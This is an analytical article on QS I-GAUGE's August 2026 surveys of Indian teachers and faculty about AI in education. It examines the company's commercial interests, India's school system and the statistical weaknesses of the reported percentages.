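# AI in Indian schools and universities: the QS I-GAUGE surveys of August 2026

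## Who published the reports, and what kind of school system do they describe?

On 24 August 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported that only 13% of Indian schools had achieved advanced, system-wide integration of artificial intelligence (AI). It also reported that 91% of schoolteachers wanted clear limits on students' use of AI in academic work, and that 78% of college and university teachers feared overuse would weaken students' independent thinking. The story combined two separate reports by QS I-GAUGE, a company that rates Indian educational institutions.

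The 13% and the 91% come from QS I-GAUGE's *AI integration in school education* (2026) (the school report), and the 78% comes from QS I-GAUGE's *AI adoption in Indian higher education* (2026) (the higher education report). The school survey covered 1,209 teachers at 71 schools, and the higher education survey covered 1,118 faculty at 146 institutions, according to *Only 13 per cent schools achieve system-wide AI integration in India* (2026), Telangana Today's version of the PTI story. The 78% therefore reflects the views of higher education faculty, not schoolteachers, though a quick reading of the news could easily suggest otherwise.

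### QS I-GAUGE and its business

The "QS" in QS I-GAUGE is QS Quacquarelli Symonds, a for-profit company in London that has produced the QS World University Rankings since 2004. QS I-GAUGE says in its FAQ that its operator is QS-ERA India Private Limited, a joint venture between QS and India's ERA Foundation. Elsewhere on its website, it calls itself a "specialised subsidiary" of QS. These descriptions can both be true if QS holds the larger share. QS claims "complete operational control" of the rating process, and two of the four board members are QS executives.

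QS I-GAUGE rates each institution against a fixed standard instead of ranking institutions against one another, so any number of them can earn the top grade. It is modelled on QS Stars, an international scheme that has assessed more than 800 universities by QS's own count. An older document, QS I-GAUGE's *FAQs*, explains that India got its own version because QS Stars cannot evaluate institutions that award no degrees of their own, and the country has over 40,000 colleges that teach for degrees awarded by a parent university. QS I-GAUGE added ratings for schools in August 2020.

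To be rated, a school must apply and must teach up to class 10 or 12, which rules out primary schools. (That condition applies to the ratings; the AI survey was a separate exercise.) An analyst briefs a contact at the school, who then has six to eight weeks to send in data and supporting documents. The school itself sends its pupils, parents and teachers the links to an anonymous survey. Analysts then take another ten to twelve weeks to check the material online, without visiting the school. According to QS I-GAUGE's *School Rating*, the QS Intelligence Unit in London also reviews the assessment. The school receives a scorecard, an overall badge and badges for single criteria such as teaching and learning or health and safety, on a scale from Bronze to Platinum+. It may display the badges for two years, after which it needs a new audit to keep them.

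QS I-GAUGE gives conflicting accounts of whether it publishes every result. In its description of the rating process, it promises that all results appear on its website, but in its FAQ it promises to publish a result only after the institution has consented by email. If the FAQ is accurate, a school can keep a disappointing result private, and the public list will look better than the full set of audited schools.

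Institutions evidently pay for this. QS I-GAUGE's FAQ calls them clients and directs schools to the sales team "for further discussion on pricing", and again when a licence runs out. It quotes no fee. As a safeguard, the company says its sales staff take no part in communication about an audit and only the analysts see the data.

That arrangement is hard to square with QS I-GAUGE's claim to be India's "most credible and independent" rating system for educational institutions. PTI also called it independent, in a sentence that follows the company's self-description almost phrase by phrase, including the "luminaries" of Indian education whose knowledge it draws on. QS I-GAUGE is independent in the sense that it is a private body and not part of the government, but the word is misleading if it suggests that the company has no financial tie to the institutions it rates. Credit rating agencies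 work on similar terms, since the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, and the worry is that this gives the agencies a reason to keep their customers happy.

QS also has a commercial interest in AI. In its *AI Capability Assessment*, QS examines how far a university has integrated AI into its governance, operations, teaching and research, and the university can then display an official badge. The assessment builds on a free framework that QS developed with Microsoft and the cloud-computing company AWS, which both sell AI services, and with several universities and business schools and UK government representatives. QS presents the assessment as the next step for a university that has read the framework.

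So the survey's evidence that institutions are unevenly prepared for AI is also evidence of a market for QS. Ashwin Fernandes, chair of QS India, used the product's name when he spoke to the press about the reports on their release. He said the goal should be "responsible AI capability" and not simply greater adoption, which is a sensible position.

None of this is evidence that anyone adjusted a figure. Either result could serve the commercial interest, because low readiness helps to sell assessments and high readiness flatters existing clients. The connection is also weaker for schools, since QS designed the AI assessment only for higher education. The interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions. The scale runs from "no readiness" to "advanced, system-wide integration", so more AI counts as progress, and a school that had carefully decided to keep AI out of most classrooms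 would probably score near the bottom.

### From the survey to the news story

The surveys opened in June 2026 to any educator in India. EducationWorld's *QS I-GAUGE launches nationwide AI adoption survey for educators* linked to two online questionnaires, one for school educators and one for faculty, each taking about ten minutes. QS I-GAUGE said the results would provide "national-level data" on the opportunities and difficulties of AI in education and on the support institutions need. Its managing director, Ravin Nair, spoke of shaping policies and training programmes.

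Both reports are dated 18 August. Two days later the company opened a summit on AI in education at a hotel in Gandhinagar, the capital of the western state of Gujarat. The first day, 20 August, was for higher education and the second was for schools. QS I-GAUGE's announcement, *National Summit on AI in Indian Education*, said the event would help institutions move from "fragmented AI adoption" to something more structured, and listed "institutional benchmarking" among the subjects. The summit had commercial sponsors and included awards for institutions that QS I-GAUGE had rated. The company's fuller event page listed speakers from Intel, the campus-software firm Digii and Jio Platforms, the digital arm of the conglomerate Reliance Industries. Most of the other speakers were university vice-chancellors, owners of school groups and principals, including the heads of well-known private schools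 such as Mayo and Scindia.

These are the people who decide whether an institution buys a rating, and the company had new survey results to show them. Companies often time their research this way, and the timing is no reason to doubt the data. It helps explain why two surveys of different professions came out on the same day and were reported as a single story. PTI published its report three days after the summit closed and quoted only Fernandes by name.

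### The schools behind the percentages

The Indian government counts the country's schools every year in a database called the Unified District Information System for Education Plus (UDISE+). For 2025–26 it recorded about 1.467 million schools, 10.3 million teachers and 247.2 million pupils, according to *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), a summary by the government's Press Information Bureau. The average school has 169 pupils and seven teachers, but many are tiny. Just over 100,000, or about one in fifteen, have a single teacher, and it is hard to say what "system-wide integration" would mean there.

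Indian schools are divided mainly by who runs them and who pays for them. The state runs government schools. Private bodies run aided schools with public money and unaided schools without it. Business Standard's *Number of schools shrinks by over 84,000 in India in eight years* (2026) reported that 68.5% of schools in 2025–26 were government, 5.4% were aided and 23% were private, which leaves about 3% in other categories.

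Jadhav's *Why 4 in 10 Indian children go to private schools*, written for the data-journalism outlet IndiaSpend, uses the same database but counts pupils instead of schools. It finds 48% of pupils in government schools and 40% in unaided ones. Unaided schools have a larger share of pupils than of schools because they average roughly 290 pupils, compared with fewer than 120 in government schools. So 13% of schools, for example, could have many more or many fewer than 13% of pupils, depending on which schools are included.

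ThePrint reported in July 2026 that government schools lost nearly 8.6 million pupils between 2023–24 and 2025–26, while unaided schools gained more than 8.8 million. Families spend about ten times as much per pupil in private schools as in government ones (28,693 rupees a year against 2,863), but Jadhav also cites a 2019 review that found low-fee schools make up a substantial part of the private sector. Private schools teach 64.5% of pupils in the southern state of Telangana but 6.3% in West Bengal, in the east.

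India's constitution lets both the national parliament and the state legislatures make laws on education, so no single authority decides what all these schools do. The central government issues national policy, most recently the National Education Policy of 2020, and its National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT) writes the national curriculum and model textbooks. The states run most government schools, hire their teachers and decide how closely to follow NCERT's textbooks.

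Examination boards, a further layer of the system, set the syllabus and the public examinations that pupils sit at the end of class 10 and class 12, at about 16 and 18. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) is a national board whose affiliated schools include both government and private ones. The Council for the Indian School Certificate Examinations is a smaller national board, used mainly by private schools. The states have their own boards, and some expensive private schools enter pupils for foreign qualifications such as the International Baccalaureate. So when 91% of teachers ask for clear limits on students' use of AI, there is no single body for them to ask. The CBSE can write rules for its affiliates, but a government school under a state board would look to its state. Until those rules exist, head teachers may have to set their own.

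### What "AI in schools" can mean

The phrase covers three activities that need different things from a school. The first is teaching pupils what AI systems are, how they learn from data and where they go wrong. A teacher can do a fair amount of this with a textbook and a blackboard. The second is the use of AI tools by pupils and teachers. A pupil might ask a chatbot to explain a chemistry problem or write an essay, and a teacher might use one to draft a lesson plan. This requires devices and an internet connection, and it raises the questions about cheating and dependence that worry the survey's respondents. The third is administration, where software might draw up timetables, track attendance or answer parents' queries without pupils using it.

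QS I-GAUGE's call for responses covered AI in teaching, learning, assessment, research and administration. The list includes the use of tools and the running of the institution, but not AI as a school subject. The 91% and the 78% both concern students who use AI tools for their work, but the meaning of the 13% for "system-wide integration" is less clear. Depending on how a teacher understood the phrase, a school might count because its office runs on AI software while its pupils never open a chatbot, or because pupils use chatbots in every lesson. Rules for student use would matter far more in the second school than in the first.

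## What did the teachers and faculty say?

The survey figures below come from PTI's story, as published in Telangana Today. QS I-GAUGE offers both reports for download on its website, but most people will have read the findings in PTI's story, which quotes long passages from each. The story gives percentages but leaves out the wording of the questions, the answer options, how many people skipped each question, and how QS I-GAUGE defines the stages at which it places schools. Some figures are hard to interpret without these details. For example, four in five faculty members say their institutions are ready, but PTI does not explain what they are ready for.

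QS I-GAUGE announced in June that the surveys would ask about educators' "usage patterns" as well as their perceptions and readiness, according to Education21's *QS I-GAUGE Launches Nationwide AI Adoption Survey for Schools and Higher Education* (2026). PTI's story gives no figures for how many teachers or faculty use AI, how often, or for what. The percentages it reports may therefore combine the opinions of people who use a chatbot every day with those of people who have barely tried one.

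### The school report

The 1,209 teachers who answered work at 71 schools, an average of 17 per school. The schools are in 21 of India's 36 states and Union Territories (regions that the central government administers). QS I-GAUGE divides schools into seven readiness stages:

| Readiness stage | Share of schools, as reported |
|---|---|
| Advanced, system-wide integration | 13% |
| Structured implementation | 25% |
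| Partial implementation | 14% |
| Pilot | 5% |
| Exploration | 25% |
| Awareness | 15% |
| No readiness | 3% |

PTI calls these shares of schools, but teachers answered the questions, which affects how the 13% can be interpreted. PTI also lists the stages below the top one by size of share, so the table orders them by the ordinary meaning of their names. Most are easy to rank, but without definitions, placing structured implementation above partial implementation is only a fair guess.

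It is also unclear what moves a school from one stage to the next. If two science teachers spend a term trying out a chatbot with their classes, colleagues could reasonably call that exploration, a pilot or partial implementation.

In the report, QS I-GAUGE says that "only" 25% of schools have begun structured implementation. That is too low on any ordinary reading, because schools at the advanced stage must also have begun it. Including them brings the share to 38%, adding partial implementation brings it to 52%, and adding pilots brings it to 57%. PTI led its story with the 13% of schools at the advanced stage, but it would have been just as faithful to the data to say that more than half of the schools had started to put AI into practice. The headline of Free Press Journal's *India's AI Education Push Faces Readiness Gap*, another version of the same story, went slightly further and described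 schools with "advanced" integration as having "fully integrated" AI.

Among teachers, 88% said their school's leaders regarded AI as vital to "future-ready education", and 86% said their school was prepared to offer organised training for staff. QS I-GAUGE then introduces the uneven readiness stages with "yet", as if they were in tension with these figures.

A principal can think AI vital, and be willing to pay for a training course, before anyone at the school has done anything with it. "Prepared to offer" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the school has a course ready or only that it likes the idea. The figures show that many schools are at this early stage. If the stage percentages are shares of teachers, 43% of teachers work at schools that have not gone beyond exploration, and at least 29% (86 + 43 − 100) work at schools that are prepared to train their staff but have not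 yet run a pilot.

The 88% is also a share of teachers, not of school leaders. Schools averaged 17 respondents each, so many teachers were describing the same principal. A few large groups of respondents at schools with keen leaders could raise the figure well above the share of leaders who are keen. Teachers can also report only what leaders say about AI, and leaders may express more support for it than their budgets reflect.

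In PTI's wording, 91% of teachers believe schools need to establish "clear parameters defining boundaries" for students' use of AI in academic work, the highest agreement that PTI reports from either survey. Few teachers seem likely to object to that, since a teacher who wants to ban chatbots from homework could agree, and so could one who wants to use them freely and is tired of not knowing whether the school allows it. The figure is good evidence that teachers want clarity, but it doesn't show how strict the rules should be or what they should contain.

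PTI also does not report how many schools already have such rules. A teacher at a school with a good policy might agree that policies are necessary, so the 91% does not measure how many schools lack one.

Teachers wanted rules for themselves too. Their top priorities included protocols for "faculty use", which in a school survey presumably means use by teachers, as well as cyber safety and frameworks for academic integrity, though PTI gives no percentages for these. Rules that covered only pupils would leave open whether teachers may use AI to mark pupils' essays.

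In the school report, teachers said parents' main concerns were data privacy (77%), cognitive dependence (77%) and increased screen time (76%). Cognitive dependence presumably means that children come to rely on AI to think for them.

The 77% figure is the share of teachers who named privacy as something parents worry about. QS I-GAUGE did not survey parents, so the figure does not measure how many of them worry about privacy. Teachers hear mostly from the parents who come to meetings or write to the school, so a few loud complaints may lead every teacher in the staff room to report the same concern. Teachers may also attribute their own worries to parents. PTI gives no figure for how many schoolteachers themselves fear for pupils' thinking, and the figure for parents' concerns is a poor substitute.

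The three concerns that teachers attributed to parents are within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank. The shares add up to 230%, so teachers must have been free to name at least three concerns. If everyone answered, at least 30% of teachers (77 + 77 + 76 − 200) named all three. Many teachers therefore seem to think that parents are worried about AI in general rather than about one particular danger.

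### The higher education report

The 1,118 faculty who answered work at 146 institutions in 27 states and Union Territories, an average of fewer than eight per institution. The table gives PTI's figures and the verb PTI uses for each answer, because the verbs are the best available clue to how QS I-GAUGE asked the questions.

| Finding | Share of faculty | PTI's verb |
|---|---|---|
| Their institution is ready | four in five | say |
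| AI could make administrative work more efficient | 83% | said |
| AI will improve students' academic performance | 76% | believe |
| Relying too heavily on AI will reduce independent thinking and problem-solving | 78% | are concerned |
| Academic dishonesty is a concern | 72% | selected |
| Students' excessive dependence on AI to complete work is a concern | 63% | selected |
| Hands-on training workshops are needed | 71% | cited |
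| Premium, enterprise-level AI tools are needed | 61% | cited |

The "four in five" for higher education and the 13% for schools are different measures, so they don't show that Indian colleges are far ahead of Indian schools. PTI reports a seven-stage scale for schools but only a plain "ready" for higher education, and faculty could consider a college ready when it has barely started. The closest match in the school report is probably the 86% of teachers who said their school was prepared to offer training, and by that measure schools and colleges look similar.

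The faculty's requests also suggest that they use "ready" in a modest sense. When QS I-GAUGE asked what would help their institutions adopt AI, 71% cited hands-on workshops and 61% cited access to premium, enterprise-level tools, the paid versions an organisation buys for its staff. If "four in five" is 80% and the same people answered both questions, at least 51% of faculty consider their institution ready and also say workshops would help. They can hardly mean that the staff already know how to use AI. They may mean that the institution is willing, or that it has decent internet access and a committee.

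In the faculty survey, 83% said only that AI *could* make administrative work more efficient. This is the highest figure that PTI gives from the survey, and the least controversial. Faculty spend much of their time on forms, timetables and reports, and they can welcome help with those without taking a view on whether students should use a chatbot.

The passage that PTI quotes from the report omits "per cent", so it reads "seventy-eight of the faculty" are concerned about students' thinking. Taken literally, that would be 7% of the sample. There is no real doubt that the figure is 78%, because PTI gives 78 per cent earlier in the story and the sentence after the omission uses "per cent" for a similar finding.

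### Better performance and weaker thinking

Among faculty, 76% expect AI to improve students' academic performance and 78% are concerned that it will weaken students' thinking, so more than half must hold both views.

At least 54% of the faculty surveyed, or about 600 of the 1,118 respondents, both expect better performance and are concerned about thinking. Of every 100 respondents, 78 are concerned and only 24 do not expect better performance, so at least 54 of those concerned must also expect it. The overlap could be as high as 76%, if everyone who expects better performance is also concerned, and would be about 59% if the two views were unrelated.

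The 54% figure assumes that the same people answered both questions. If a tenth of respondents skipped one question and a different tenth skipped the other, the guaranteed overlap would fall to about 39% of the whole sample. Rounding could lower the 54% by only one point. PTI does not report how many people skipped questions, but online questionnaires of this length often have few unanswered questions. It seems likely that around half of the faculty or more hold both views.

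Faculty can consistently believe both that AI improves academic performance and that it weakens students' thinking. Academic performance usually means marks, and a student who uses a chatbot to improve an essay may well get a better mark but may also get less practice at working out an argument. Faculty opinions cannot settle whether AI does weaken students' thinking, which would have to be tested by experiment.

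The two statements also concern different amounts of use, so a person can consistently agree with both. As the report words them, the positive one is about "using AI" and the negative one is about "relying too heavily" on it. The phrase "too heavily" already implies harm, which makes the negative statement hard to disagree with. If QS I-GAUGE had asked whether ordinary, permitted use of AI would weaken independent thinking, fewer faculty might have agreed, and the answer would have been more useful to a college deciding what to permit.

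The hopeful statement has a different fault. At least as the report words it, it combines two claims, that AI will "boost students' overall academic performance and create a more productive learning experience". A lecturer who expects higher marks but less learning has no good way to respond, and some of the 76% who agreed may have believed only one of the claims.

Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with almost any statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. It tends to be strongest when people answer quickly or have no firm opinion, and it would inflate both the hopeful and the worried answers. The three statements on the effects of AI got similar levels of agreement, at 83%, 78% and 76%, although two are favourable to AI and one is not. That pattern is equally consistent with acquiescence and with a profession that sees both benefits and risks. A survey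 could test for acquiescence by giving half of the respondents the opposite statement, for example that students who use AI heavily will still learn to think for themselves. If large majorities agreed with each version, the 78% agreement with the original would mean very little. PTI does not mention any such check.

### Why similar worries got 78% and 63%

Faculty appear to have expressed much the same worry twice in the survey. In one place, 78% were concerned that heavy reliance on AI would reduce independent thinking and problem-solving. In another, 63% selected the risk that students would depend too much on AI to complete their work. The 15-point gap is large if the two worries are the same.

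Much of the gap between the 78% and 63% figures could come from the form of the questions. PTI's verbs suggest that QS I-GAUGE presented the 78% item as a statement to agree or disagree with, and the 63% item as one entry in a list of concerns. Respondents can agree with a statement without weighing that worry against others, whereas a list leads them to compare several.

For example, 78 of 100 faculty members might be worried about dependence on AI. Each is asked to tick two items on a list that also includes cheating, privacy, bias and false information. If 15 of the 78 are more worried about cheating and privacy, they will tick those, and dependence will get 63 ticks even though nobody has changed their mind. The effect is weaker if the list has no limit on ticks, but people hurrying through a ten-minute questionnaire often tick the first few items that seem right and move on.

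It is unclear whether QS I-GAUGE limited how many items faculty could tick. They could tick at least two, since 72% selected dishonesty and 63% selected dependence. At least 35% selected both, again assuming that everyone answered.

Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in opinion. The 78% figure is for a prediction about what happens if students rely on AI too heavily. A lecturer can accept that prediction but believe that few students at her own college rely on AI that much, and so might leave dependence off her list of concerns. The items also cover different harms. A student might depend on AI to finish every assignment and still think well in an oral examination, though most faculty would probably not expect this. Separating these explanations from the effect of the format would require the questionnaire and, ideally, an experiment that gave different respondents different versions.

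The figures are comparable only within the same question. Dishonesty (72%) and dependence (63%) apparently come from one list, so more faculty chose dishonesty. The 78% comes from a different question, so its being higher than 72% doesn't show that faculty worry more about thinking than about cheating. If QS I-GAUGE had asked faculty whether they agreed with a statement about cheating, the result might have been 90%.

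A survey of faculty in the United States shows how much the answer options can affect the results. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, asked how important it was for colleges to bring generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) into classrooms and campus life. It published the share who chose each answer. 18% called generative AI essential across the institution, 13% called it useful but not vital, and 15% considered it harmful. The largest group, 53%, said it depends on the context.

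Suppose the centre had asked its respondents only to agree or disagree that colleges should adopt generative AI. The 53% would have had to choose one answer or the other. Support would have been 31% if they had all disagreed and 84% if they had all agreed, even though their opinions were the same. Readers can allow for this because the centre printed its questions and answers. They can't do the same with PTI's account of the Indian surveys, and some of the large majorities it reports may include many people who would have said "it depends" if they could.

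### How QS I-GAUGE reads the results

In the school report, QS I-GAUGE describes a "fragmented landscape". Schools are spread across the seven stages, as anyone would expect with a seven-step scale and schools as varied as India's. "Fragmented" also suggests that schools lack a common direction and suffer for it, but the percentages provide no evidence of either. A single survey also can't show whether schools at the lower stages are stuck or moving up quickly. The description suits the company's August summit, which it advertised in much the same terms.

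Ashwin Fernandes was more hopeful. He called for responsible capability, not just adoption, and told the press that India wanted to create AI, not just consume it. He predicted that the leading institutions would be those that "combine innovation with inclusion, academic integrity and human judgement".

Some of this follows from the surveys. The faculty's concerns about dishonesty and independent thinking are good reasons to care about integrity and judgement, and the demand for workshops suggests that buying software will not be enough. Other claims go beyond what PTI reports. None of its figures separates rich schools from poor ones, or cities from villages, so they cannot show whether AI is spreading inclusively. India's prospects as a creator of AI depend on research, money and computing power, and a survey about classrooms has little bearing on them. The prediction about which institutions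 will lead is also untested, since PTI does not report how well students learn at schools in the different stages.

Fernandes and QS I-GAUGE's Ravin Nair made a similar point in their welcome message for the summit, writing that AI's true impact on education "will depend on how responsibly and thoughtfully we adopt it". They assumed that institutions will adopt AI and that the only question is how. But a teacher who wants firm limits may think that the responsible choice in some lessons, or for younger children, is not to use it.

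## Does the 13% figure describe India's schools?

QS I-GAUGE heard from teachers at 71 schools, roughly one in every 20,000 in India. A small sample can describe a large population, and pollsters often describe whole countries by surveying a thousand or so people. But the 13% figure can describe India's schools only if it is a share of schools, if the surveyed schools resemble the rest, and if teachers placed their schools at the right stage.

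The calculations below, which neither QS I-GAUGE nor PTI published, use the numbers in PTI's story, government figures on schools and a few stated assumptions.

### Schools or teachers?

PTI refers to 13% of schools, so its percentages should be shares of the 71 schools. But PTI also reports 5% at the pilot stage, and no number of schools out of 71 rounds to 5%. Three schools are 4.2%, which rounds to 4%, and four are 5.6%, which rounds to 6%.

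QS I-GAUGE might have left out a few schools where nobody answered the question, but no total of 71 schools or fewer can produce all seven published percentages. The smallest total that can is 79. A group of 1,209 teachers can produce any whole percentage, so the simplest explanation is that the figures are shares of teachers. In that case, 13% is about 157 people.

QS I-GAUGE's own descriptions also suggest this. The report's title includes the words "teacher perspective", and its web page describes the contents as "teacher viewpoints" on AI in their institutions. In the passage that Telangana Today quotes from the higher education report, the percentages are shares of "respondents". An earlier QS I-GAUGE survey on well-being also reported shares of people, such as the 93% of parents who were satisfied with school safety, according to EducationWorld's *QS I-GAUGE survey reports gains in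 campus well-being, flags stress concerns*.

A rival explanation is that an editor may have raised the pilot figure from 4% to 5% so that the column would add up to 100% instead of 99%. Suppose that 9 schools were at the advanced stage, 18 at structured implementation, 10 at partial implementation, 3 at pilot, 18 at exploration, 11 at awareness and 2 at no readiness. These counts add up to 71 and match every published percentage except the pilot figure, which should be 4%.

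That would have been an odd choice. Eleven schools are 15.49% of 71, so anyone who needed an extra point would more naturally have raised the 15 to 16. The match on the other six figures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a base of 71 can produce 72 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, and about five of any seven percentages would therefore fit by chance.

The 5% could also be a typing error. Or QS I-GAUGE could have calculated the share of teachers at each school who chose each stage, then averaged those shares across schools. That would give every school equal weight, but the result still wouldn't be a count of schools. Teachers are still the most likely base for the percentages, and QS I-GAUGE could settle the question by explaining its calculation.

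### How many schools are behind the 13%?

If the 13% is a share of teachers, the published totals are compatible with very different numbers of advanced schools. The 13% would be roughly 160 teachers. If they all worked at two schools with 80 respondents each, 3% of the 71 schools would be advanced. If they worked at 32 schools with five respondents each, the share would be 45%. The other 1,049 teachers would average 15 per school in the first case and 27 in the second.

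Even this assumes that colleagues agree about their school. If they don't, the 160 could be spread across all 71 schools, with two or three teachers in each who consider it advanced and many more who don't. Counting the advanced schools would then require a rule for resolving the disagreement.

The 13% of teachers probably corresponds to less than 13% of schools, even within the sample. The two shares are certain to match only if every school supplies the same number of respondents and colleagues give the same answer. When the numbers differ, a school with 80 respondents counts 16 times as much as a school with five. Large schools tend to have more staff who can answer, and they are also more likely to have a computer laboratory and someone to run it.

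The surveyed schools are also larger than most. On average, 17 teachers responded from each school, so the schools average at least 17 teachers, more than twice the national average of seven. PTI calls them "K-12 institutions", which normally means schools that teach from kindergarten to class 12. If PTI meant the term literally, the survey included none of the many Indian schools that stop at class 5 or class 8.

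### How precise could the figure be?

If QS I-GAUGE had drawn its 1,209 teachers at random, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 1,209), or 1.9 percentage points. That would give a range of about 11% to 15%. Ranges calculated this way should contain the true figure in 95 of every 100 samples.

That formula treats every answer as a separate piece of information. But 17 colleagues who describe the same school provide less information about India's schools than 17 teachers at 17 different schools. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate:

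design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of respondents per school, about 17, and ρ (rho) measures how alike colleagues' answers are. ρ is 0 if colleagues agree no more often than people at different schools do, and 1 if everyone at a school gives the same answer. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

| How alike colleagues' answers are (ρ) | Design effect | Random sample of equal value | Margin on the 13% |
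|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,209 teachers | ±1.9 points |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 208 teachers | ±4.6 points |
| 1 | 17 | 71 teachers | ±7.8 points |

The middle value comes from the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs to compare teachers' working lives. The OECD's *TALIS 2018 Technical Report* (2019) explains that the survey's planners assumed a ρ of 0.3 and asked each country to sample at least 4,000 teachers, 20 at each of 200 schools. After allowing for non-response and similarities between teachers at the same school, they expected this sample to be as precise as a simple random sample of 433 teachers. Earlier rounds had shown a ρ below 0.3 in most countries.

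For the stage question, though, a ρ of 0.3 may be too low. Colleagues can reasonably differ about how they like to teach, but here QS I-GAUGE asked them to describe the same school. If they all described it correctly, ρ would be 1 and the 1,209 answers would provide no more information than 71 independent answers. A low ρ would give a smaller margin of error, but it would also mean that colleagues often disagreed about which stage their school had reached, so their answers would be a poor guide to the schools themselves.

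The margins in the table are also calculated as if every school supplied 17 respondents. Uneven numbers widen the margin, because much of the sample then comes from a few schools. In an open survey, the standard deviation of respondents per school could quite possibly be as large as the average. The margin at a ρ of 0.3 would then rise from 4.6 points to about 6.3.

PTI gives no margin of error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, expects anyone who uses a random sample to publish one. The *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements* also tells them to discuss whether they adjusted it for clustering. But QS I-GAUGE's sample wasn't random, which is a deeper problem that adjusting for clustering wouldn't solve.

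### Who answered?

Anyone with the public link could fill in the questionnaire, so the sample is self-selected. The organisers of TALIS, by contrast, pick schools at random and then pick teachers at random within them, as the OECD's *Technical notes on sampling, participation rates and adjudication* describe for the 2024 round. A teacher's interest in the subject therefore does not affect their chance of being invited.

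The average of 17 respondents per school is a clue to how people found the survey. If 1,209 of India's more than 10 million schoolteachers had each come across the link independently, hardly any two would have worked at the same school. It is much more likely that someone at each school, perhaps the principal, sent the link to the whole staff. (QS I-GAUGE could also have discarded schools with only a handful of replies, which would raise the average.)

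Selection probably happened in two steps, first when a principal decided to circulate the survey and then when some of the teachers decided to fill it in. A principal who passes on a questionnaire about AI from a ratings company is likely to be interested in AI, ratings or both. Schools that already dealt with QS I-GAUGE were also more likely to hear about the survey, and the company's clients are used to sending its survey links to their teachers as part of being rated.

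The 13% figure may not cover any government schools, which make up more than two-thirds of India's schools. Education21's published list of eligible schools has five types: private aided, private unaided, international, trust-run and government aided. Government aided schools are privately run, so the list includes no state-run schools.

This may have been careless drafting. The survey was nominally open to any educator in India, and EducationWorld describes the eligible schools only as "across different educational boards and curricula". A government schoolteacher who found the link could probably have taken the survey. But the head of a government school who read the list had good reason to think the survey was meant for other schools. QS I-GAUGE could clear this up by publishing how many of the 71 schools were government, aided and unaided.

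If the sample included no government schools, the 13% could be accurate for aided and unaided schools but far too high for India as a whole. Aided and unaided schools make up about 28% of all schools, so they would add just under 4 percentage points to the national figure. For that figure to reach 13%, government schools would have to be as advanced as private ones, which seems unlikely when a third of all Indian schools lack an internet connection.

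### The effect of self-selection

Self-selection distorts a survey figure when the people who answer differ from those who don't in what the survey measures. Suppose just under 5% of India's teachers work at schools they would describe as advanced, and these teachers are three times as likely as others to answer. They would then make up 13% of respondents. If teachers at advanced schools were instead only a third as likely to answer, perhaps because they were tired of questionnaires about AI, a true share of 31% would also appear as 13%.

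The first direction is more plausible. Schools with a large AI programme have something to report and a reason to care about the results, while a teacher whose school has never discussed AI may see little point in spending ten minutes on the survey. But at individual schools, the opposite can happen. A teacher who resents an AI system her principal imposed may be the first to respond, and she may describe the school as less advanced than it is.

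A margin of error can't correct for any of this, because it only measures how much results would vary by chance if someone repeated the same random draw. If QS I-GAUGE repeated its open call, it would probably attract the same sorts of schools and make much the same error. Recruiting 100,000 respondents in the same way would remove almost all the random error, but the sample still wouldn't represent India's schools.

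Pollsters have argued for years about volunteer online panels. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), the work of an AAPOR task force, advised researchers to avoid these panels when they want to "accurately estimate population values". The task force found that random samples were generally more accurate where researchers could check both kinds against a census or administrative records. Election polls were a partial exception, since some volunteer panels had predicted results as well as random samples did. Doug Rivers of Stanford University, a member of the task force, had his name taken off the report because he disagreed with its conclusions.

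The task force was writing about panels of people who sign up to take surveys regularly. An open link is, if anything, a weaker method, because a panel company collects details about its members and can use them to choose a balanced group for each survey. QS I-GAUGE had to accept whoever responded.

AAPOR once opposed reporting any margin of error for volunteer samples, and Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, still quotes its warning that such a margin is "misleading". AAPOR relaxed its position in 2015 and now allows researchers to report a measure of precision if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they checked the model's assumptions (AAPOR, 2016). The calculations in the table above are not based on such a model. They show how uncertain the 13% would be even under better conditions than the real ones, so "plus or minus 4.6 points" is not a valid margin of error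 for the published figure.

Researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it. If it has too few teachers from government schools, they can count each of those teachers several times. This works only if the government teachers who answered resemble those who didn't, which is a strong assumption, and it can't work if the sample contains none. OPRE (2024), a United States government brief on volunteer samples, makes the same point about online panels, which people without internet access have no chance of joining. Indian teachers are easier to reach because they can often use their own phones, but they won't get a survey link from a principal who never hears of the survey.

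### Can teachers place their own school on a scale?

Even in a perfect sample, respondents may not know how widely their school uses AI. A physics teacher knows what happens in her own classroom and may have a fair idea of what her department does. But "system-wide" integration also covers the primary section, the examinations office and the accounts department, and she may know little about those. She could rate the school too low because she has never seen the AI software in the front office, or too high because the principal talks about AI at every staff meeting.

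Only 6% of teachers call their school's AI policy clear, according to an article on the education findings of Stanford University's AI Index (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*). That figure isn't specific to India, and unclear rules can be the school's fault rather than the teachers'. But teachers who can't tell what their school's policy is will also struggle with the much harder question of how far the school has integrated AI.

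The best comparison comes from Croatia, where researchers assessed how well 151 schools used digital technology in general. In *Development of a Model to Assess the Digitally Mature Schools in Croatia* (2017), the schools rated themselves notably higher than outside evaluators did. The researchers suggested that this was because the schools had little experience of evaluating themselves and worked from written guidelines, while the evaluators had received extra training.

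The Croatian schools used a detailed scale that, according to the OECD, had five levels, from "basic" to "e-mature", and covered 38 elements in areas such as planning, teaching and equipment. A ten-minute questionnaire that also covers parents, training and priorities has little room for that much detail. Indian teachers who had to choose a stage from a short description probably found it harder to rate their schools accurately than the Croatian schools did. They may also have had a reason to rate them generously, since the link seems to have come from their own employer. QS I-GAUGE promised confidentiality, but not every teacher will have trusted that promise.

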